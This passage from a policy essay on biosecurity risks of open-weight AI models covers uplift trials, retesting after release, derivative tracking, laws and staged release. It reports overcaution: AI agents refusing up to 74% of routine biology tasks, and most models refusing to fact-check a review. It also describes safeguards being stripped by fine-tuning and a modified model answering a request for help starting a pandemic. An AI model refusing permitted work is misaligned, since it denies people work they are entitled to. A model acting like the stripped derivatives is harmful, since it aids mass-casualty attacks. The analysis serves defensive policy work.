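By a standard calculation, such a trial would also need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. Active Site's groups were less than a quarter of that size. Its trial cost $1.9 million, and the organiser writing for METR thinks experienced staff are harder to find than the money. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

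A careful trial also takes months, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. An open-weight developer would have to wait for the result before releasing the model, because it could not tighten the safeguards afterwards.

Even then, the trial would measure help with only parts of an attack, because nobody can let participants carry out a real one. Estimating harm from the uplift would still require judgment about how many people would try an attack and what else would stop them. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That increase is much smaller than the uplift, but it would still be serious.

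Overestimating the danger also hinders legitimate work. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 set-ups, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the work by hand.

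Developers can correct excessive refusals in a later version. If they withhold the weights, scientists also cannot retrain the model for their own work, as FutureHouse did with Llama, or study its safety. But developers can still publish the weights later. That is a good reason to wait several months for a trial result, though it does much less to justify keeping a model closed for years because of a benchmark score alone.

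## Proposals for testing open models again after release

Even a developer that waits for a laboratory trial learns only how the model performed on one date, and people keep making additions for as long as they use the weights. Several groups have therefore proposed testing open-weight models again after release, but they mean different things by it. A tester might repeat the old test on the same weights, test those weights with additions that did not exist at release, or test derivatives that other people have published. A government or developer might also revise the threshold for what counts as dangerous without retesting the model.

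In the earlier notation, new additions change a, derivatives change w, and a revised threshold changes the number that M(w, a) has to stay below. Repeating the old test changes none of these, so if a downloaded model scores 48% in March and 51% in September on the same questions with the same software, the difference is probably chance.

One workable division of labour would be as follows.

| Activity | What would trigger it | Who could do it | Who could pay |
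|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the old test | A mistake in the test, leaked questions, or a change in how a company hosts the model | The test's makers | The test's funders, since each run is cheap |
| Testing the same weights with new additions | A much better scaffold, a stronger teacher model, new data or a sharp fall in running costs | The developer or a government institute | The developer for its strongest models, and governments for the rest |
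| Testing popular derivatives | Many downloads, or a description that mentions training in biology | Hosting platforms, with outside testers | The platforms, and companies that publish commercial derivatives |
| Revising the threshold | New laboratory trials, a change in defences, or a series of releases that each add a little | Governments, with advice from biosecurity experts | Governments |

The hardest question is who should pay for retesting. Charging developers seems fair because they benefit from their releases, but a company that pays to test its own model has some reason not to look very hard for problems. Public money avoids that conflict of interest and can also cover models whose developers would refuse to pay.

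AISI recommends audits with full access to a model, because tests that only send it questions cannot assess what someone could do by modifying it. Auditors depend on the developer for that access before release, but once an open-weight model is out, anyone with enough chips can fine-tune it without asking permission or signing a nondisclosure agreement.

### Repeated tests of refusals

SecureBio already runs BioTIER regularly to test how well models refuse hazardous biology requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes these runs. The test has 542 prompts in three tiers: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and harmless or borderline topics that should be open to everyone. A model gets one score for refusing prompts in the first two tiers and another for answering those in the third.

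Some scores changed a good deal after release.

| Model | What changed | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless and borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The change in Opus 5.5 took one week, from 29 October to 5 November 2026, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio links all three changes to blocks applied outside the models' weights. Most of the other models SecureBio tracked stayed steady.

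These results measure refusals rather than capability, since Opus 5.5's knowledge of biology did not change during the week. They also come from closed models, whose developers can adjust the safeguards at any time, whereas a downloaded copy of an open-weight model would give much the same result on each test. The method could still be useful for testing open-weight models hosted by companies, because hosts may put different classifiers around identical weights and change those classifiers without notice.

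A similar programme to test capability would keep the regular schedule and public results, but give the model the best additions available at the time of each test. The questions would need to be private, since a model with web access might otherwise find the answers online. Testers would also need to run the original set-up alongside the new one, so that they could tell an improvement in the tools from a fault in the test.

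A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, proposes that outsiders run a fixed set of tests on every major model released without a substantive system card. The set would include VCT and ABC-Bench, which measure biological capability. This would give many models their first published biology scores, and testers could later repeat the same tests with better tools.

### Too few first tests

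Most open-weight models lack a good initial test to compare later tests with. In the RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose evaluation approaches proportionate to those risks. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the criteria they checked, and most met none.

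Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls such testing uncommon, and adds that researchers still do not know how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Suppose testers fine-tune a year-old model, add the latest search tool and get a score of 57. If the danger threshold is 60, they know the model is close to it. But without a worst-case score from release day, they can't tell whether the model gained 5 points during the year or could have scored 57 all along. The current score is enough to warn people about that model, but to set a safety margin for the next one, the developer needs to know how quickly the score rose.

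Testers could partly fix this by running the old model with the tools that existed at its release, as well as with current ones. They would need to keep old copies of scaffolds and search indexes, and would still have to guess what a skilled attacker would have tried at the time. A worst-case test before release is much better.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues set out a fuller plan in the framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote with Z.ai. Z.ai develops the GLM models, so it would have to follow the plan itself. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights only if the risk remains acceptable after people modify them. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one.

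Under the framework, developers should re-test the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or release method. For example, if a company has tested a model behind a programming interface and then decides to publish the weights, it should not assume the old results still apply.

That is a sensible rule, but the developer itself makes most of the listed changes. Outsiders could improve the model's use of tools without telling anyone. The framework also puts this rule among the checks to make before deployment, so a developer could follow it carefully and never re-test weights it had already published.

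A better trigger would depend on events outside the company. For instance, a developer could promise to re-test a released model whenever a new addition raises a similar model's score by more than half the remaining safety margin. In the earlier example, the margin at release was 8 points and a free scaffold added 5 points in month 8, which would have triggered a test six months before new training data took the score past the threshold.

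Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect sources of information about models already released. Developers could look at how people abuse comparable closed models, monitor derivatives on public hosting sites, and share warnings and incident reports with other companies. These would help identify kinds of misuse, though Tse and colleagues accept that none would show what people do with private copies.

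The framework also includes a periodic review by developers of whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release, but it sets no schedule. Once a year is probably not often enough, since AISI found that open-weight models matched leading closed ones in cybersecurity within 4 to 7 months.

Such a review could change a decision even if no score had changed. Under the framework, the decision depends on a model's capability, the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Better screening of DNA orders might therefore make it safe to release a model that the developer had held back, while weaker screening could make an existing model unacceptable. The framework combines these factors through "holistic judgment", so outsiders would have the same difficulty checking the conclusion that METR had with OpenAI's.

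If a released model later moves into the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend its release. Tse and colleagues say only that the response must shift to the wider ecosystem. Elsewhere they identify hosting platforms as the natural place for access controls, including identity checks and monitoring. The framework would be stronger if it specified in advance who must notify the platforms and how quickly the platforms should act.

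### Finding and testing derivatives

A developer's test covers one version of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that derivatives of a model that passed could fail the same test, and that nobody has to test them before use.

Even finding the derivatives is difficult. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and earlier research had found that more than 60% of its models had no documentation of which model they came from. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of models deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards at about 7,000.

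Suppose, for illustration, that a short biology test costs $50 per model and a full worst-case test costs $20,000. Running the short test on all 7,000 models would cost $350,000, while running the full test on all of them would cost $140 million. Running the short test on every model and then the full test on only the 50 most worrying would cost $1.35 million.

If the plan's short test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, it would produce about 70 false alarms, more than the number of full tests the budget allows. Testers would have to repeat the short test on the flagged models before running any full tests.

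Testers may also be wrong to start with those 7,000 models. FAR.AI found that removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, so testers can learn much of what they need by removing the refusals from the original model themselves. A derivative trained on new biology data, or on a stronger model's answers, is more likely to have abilities that the original test missed, but it would not be among the 7,000 if its maker left the refusals intact.

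Models to retest can also be chosen by popularity. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety training, ranked small open-weight models by their number of derivatives. For each model it studied, it usually picked three or four derivatives that covered a range of training methods and uses. The researchers acknowledge that this selection favours models with public documentation.

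When the concern is ordinary users, testers can reasonably choose models by popularity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads were of models derived through two or more rounds of changes. Testing the originals and their direct derivatives could therefore cover up to 93% of downloads. But an attacker needs only one suitable model, and very few other people may have downloaded it. Testers should reserve some budget for obscure derivatives with relevant training.

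Better tools for tracing a model's origin would reduce the work of retesting. *modelDNA* describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights to estimate whether one was derived from the other. At least ten papers since 2024 have found traces of a model's origin that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. If a tool shows that a repository holds only a compressed copy of a tested model, testers can usually give that copy low priority. But such tools cannot reliably detect that one model was distilled from another, because the two may share no weights.

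Matching tools also make mistakes, and *modelDNA* treats a false match as worse than a missed one. That is the right priority when a false match might damage someone's reputation. When testers only want to know which models to examine, a missed match could do more harm, so they should accept more false matches and then check them.

Simple documentation requirements might help more than better tracing tools. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people rarely trace a model's origins, and that the reason is incomplete documentation rather than lack of interest. Users in the study wanted compulsory model cards and a declaration of each model's parent models. Hosting platforms could require both at upload. Somebody hiding a dangerous model would lie, but honest answers from everyone else would leave far fewer models to investigate.

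Even perfect records on hosting sites would not cover private copies. On this point, Tse and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on monitoring deployed AI systems.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most relevant rules. According to RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Tse and colleagues report that it also covers openly licensed models with systemic risk, whose providers should run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

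The code is less demanding about monitoring open-weight models. According to CFG, it acknowledges that monitoring is hard after release and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warning later users about risks. This approach is realistic about what developers can observe, but gives less attention to tests they could still run on their own copies.

Someone who modifies a model can also acquire legal duties. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU rules, a modifier becomes the provider of a model after significantly changing its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making the modifier responsible seems fair. But a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary biology may not know whether it has significantly changed the risk until it runs a test, and it may think it has no duty to run one. Requiring a short biology test for certain kinds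 of modification would solve that problem without treating every small change as a new model.

American rules require less. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they govern and reduce risks. Like much of the EU's regime, it mostly enforces transparency and does not prescribe particular technical measures. CFG reported in July 2025 that NIST's guidelines were voluntary and that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open-weight models. In January 2025, President Trump had rescinded the previous administration's order on safety standards and reporting.

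Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes including open-weight models in the government's review. It considers the objection that the government would test a model with its safeguards in place, while criminals would use a version without them. As an example, it reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model for help starting a pandemic, and the model answered.

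Tech Policy Press replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can detect abuse and withdraw access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes. A better reply is that the government can remove the safeguards before it tests. In the CivAI example, the modified model complied, but reviewers would still need to check whether its answer was useful.

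China's rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but CFG says they focus on issues such as content control and intellectual property. Later Chinese standards guidance calls for developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and prohibited uses. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear process for deciding when to restrict them. A failed re-test would therefore have no obvious legal consequence in Britain or the United States.

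### Whether a test is useful when nobody can recall the weights

The main objection to re-testing is that it comes too late. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker can keep the old one. Open-source software has a similar problem with updates, though users of faulty software usually want the repair, unlike someone who wants a dangerous model.

The objection is correct about existing copies, but a test can still affect future decisions, starting with the next release. Developers of biological models have sometimes justified publishing weights by saying that they filtered the training data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute summarised evidence that fine-tuning can undo this filtering. That evidence weakens the same argument for publishing the next model.

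Companies can also stop hosting a model, or add monitoring, classifiers and user bans. These measures matter most for the largest models. Few people have the equipment to run Kimi K3, so many attackers with small budgets would have to rent access. They would have fewer options if several large hosts withdrew a dangerous derivative or added safeguards. The same measures would achieve much less for gpt-oss-120b, because it fits on one chip.

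DNA-synthesis companies can act on new test results without controlling the model. A test like Advanced Screening Evasion could show them that a new scaffold helps open-weight models get past their checks. If the companies then fix those checks, the fix would protect against every copy of the model, including private ones, and also against closed models and people who use no AI.

Public-health agencies could use the results of these later tests to decide how urgently to improve outbreak detection or increase supplies. Besides a benchmark score, they would need information such as evidence from laboratory trials and an estimate of when somebody with little money could run the model.

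The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that specialist agencies partner with AI safety institutes. It cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers already assess how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. A comparable biology group could tell testers which abilities matter and receive sensitive results before the public does. This would be more useful than sending a score to an agency unfamiliar with the test.

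In the invented timeline from earlier, an early warning from a test in month 8 would have given defenders seven months to prepare for the derivative that an attacker with $1,000 could use. A test in month 14, when the model crossed the threshold, would have given them one month.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 cybersecurity report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can stop people from using GLM-5.3 this way, but browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users. Biology has fewer quick fixes like this, so its defenders need earlier warnings.

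### Cost, openness and the danger of publishing results

A duty to re-test would become more expensive over time, because developers keep adding models and cannot retire the old ones. Suppose a company has published five models and spends $200,000 on each re-test. Testing all five twice a year would cost $2 million. If it released two more models every year, the annual bill would reach $3.6 million after two years.

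The company would not have to test them all. If a newer public model is stronger in biology, no harder to modify and no more expensive to run, the older one adds little for an attacker. Testers could focus on the best public model at each attacker budget, which might mean one very large model, one that fits on a single chip and a few derivatives. They would still have to check occasionally whether an older model had gained more from a new addition.

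A large company might treat $200,000 as a normal expense, but a university could decide not to release its model because of the cost. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internals required access to weights. Closed services usually offer too little access for that kind of work, so if models were not released, some research would stop, including some safety research.

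EU law already limits the burden regulators can impose. RAND explains that the principle of proportionality requires them to match their actions to their objectives. Tse and colleagues also recommend simplified testing for models well below the frontier. A re-testing duty could therefore apply only to models that are among the strongest in biology for some attacker budget, and end when better ones replace them. A small developer would then be unlikely to face re-testing unless its model was unusually capable or unusually easy to run.

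Publishing the results can also help attackers, who learn which model to get when a tester announces that a downloadable one has just crossed a danger threshold. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they often tell its maker privately and wait for a repair before they publish. But waiting doesn't make it safer to publish results about an open-weight model, because the original model remains just as dangerous.

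Testers can still give defenders a head start by telling hosts, DNA-synthesis companies and government agencies first, then publishing a general description once those groups have had time to act. They might report that a new kind of tool raised biology scores by 5 points, without identifying the best combination of model and tool. Other developers would learn that their safety margins may be too small, while the most useful details would stay private.

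Keeping results secret also has drawbacks. Researchers cannot check them, and a developer could use a supposed danger to justify keeping a competitor's model off a hosting site. The best compromise is probably to publish the method, the size of any general change and the decision that followed, while an independent group checks the sensitive results. For most models, testers will find that little has changed, and they can publish that finding much more freely.

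### Staged release

Staged release lets a developer look for problems while it can still withdraw access. Thinking Machines proposes first letting a limited group use a model on the company's servers, then opening monitored access to the public, and eventually publishing the weights. Before publishing the weights, the company could also let customers fine-tune the model without downloading it. Fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the company can still monitor customers and stop serving them. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this idea because it offers such a fine-tuning service, called Tinker.

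Defenders use early access to find weaknesses and prepare for misuse, and vetted defenders can fine-tune the model into protective tools. Vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. A period of monitored public access then shows how a wider group tries to use the model. For biology, a developer could give early access to DNA-synthesis companies and public-health laboratories.

Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and then more people got access through an API. Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. The company said it took this approach because the model could be used for both harmful and beneficial purposes.

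This approach is especially useful for learning about additions, because thousands of customers will try more scaffolds and kinds of fine-tuning in a few months than one team of testers could. If someone finds a combination that makes the model much better at biology, the developer can test the same combination on a version of the model with refusals removed. The developer can then keep the weights private, or at least choose a larger safety margin.

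Monitored use may still give a misleading picture of misuse. Casper and colleagues argue that developers would usually want to leave fine-tuning unrestricted at this stage, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise harmful training data. That may be true of people who would use the service anyway, but others would probably avoid the monitoring and wait for the weights, especially if the developer had already announced a release date. Developers should therefore treat a lack of observed misuse as weak evidence that the model won't be misused after release, and rely more on what legitimate users and hired testers find it can do.

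Developers could add further stages by technical means, though none is ready for frontier models. A developer could let users download most of a model and keep some layers on its own server, but Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. Existing methods for doing this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

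However long the stages last, they cannot cover additions that appear afterwards. In the invented timeline, nine months of hosted access would have been long enough to see the new scaffold and the fall in the margin from 8 points to 3, but would have ended before the new training data appeared. Fifteen months would have covered both, but by then another company might have published an equally strong model. As CFG observes, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

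The developer also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what changes should cause a pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish more detailed rules. A simple rule might require a margin of at least 6 points and a rise in the best score of no more than 2 points over the previous three months. The model in the timeline would have failed both conditions in month 9, when its developer could still have kept the weights private.
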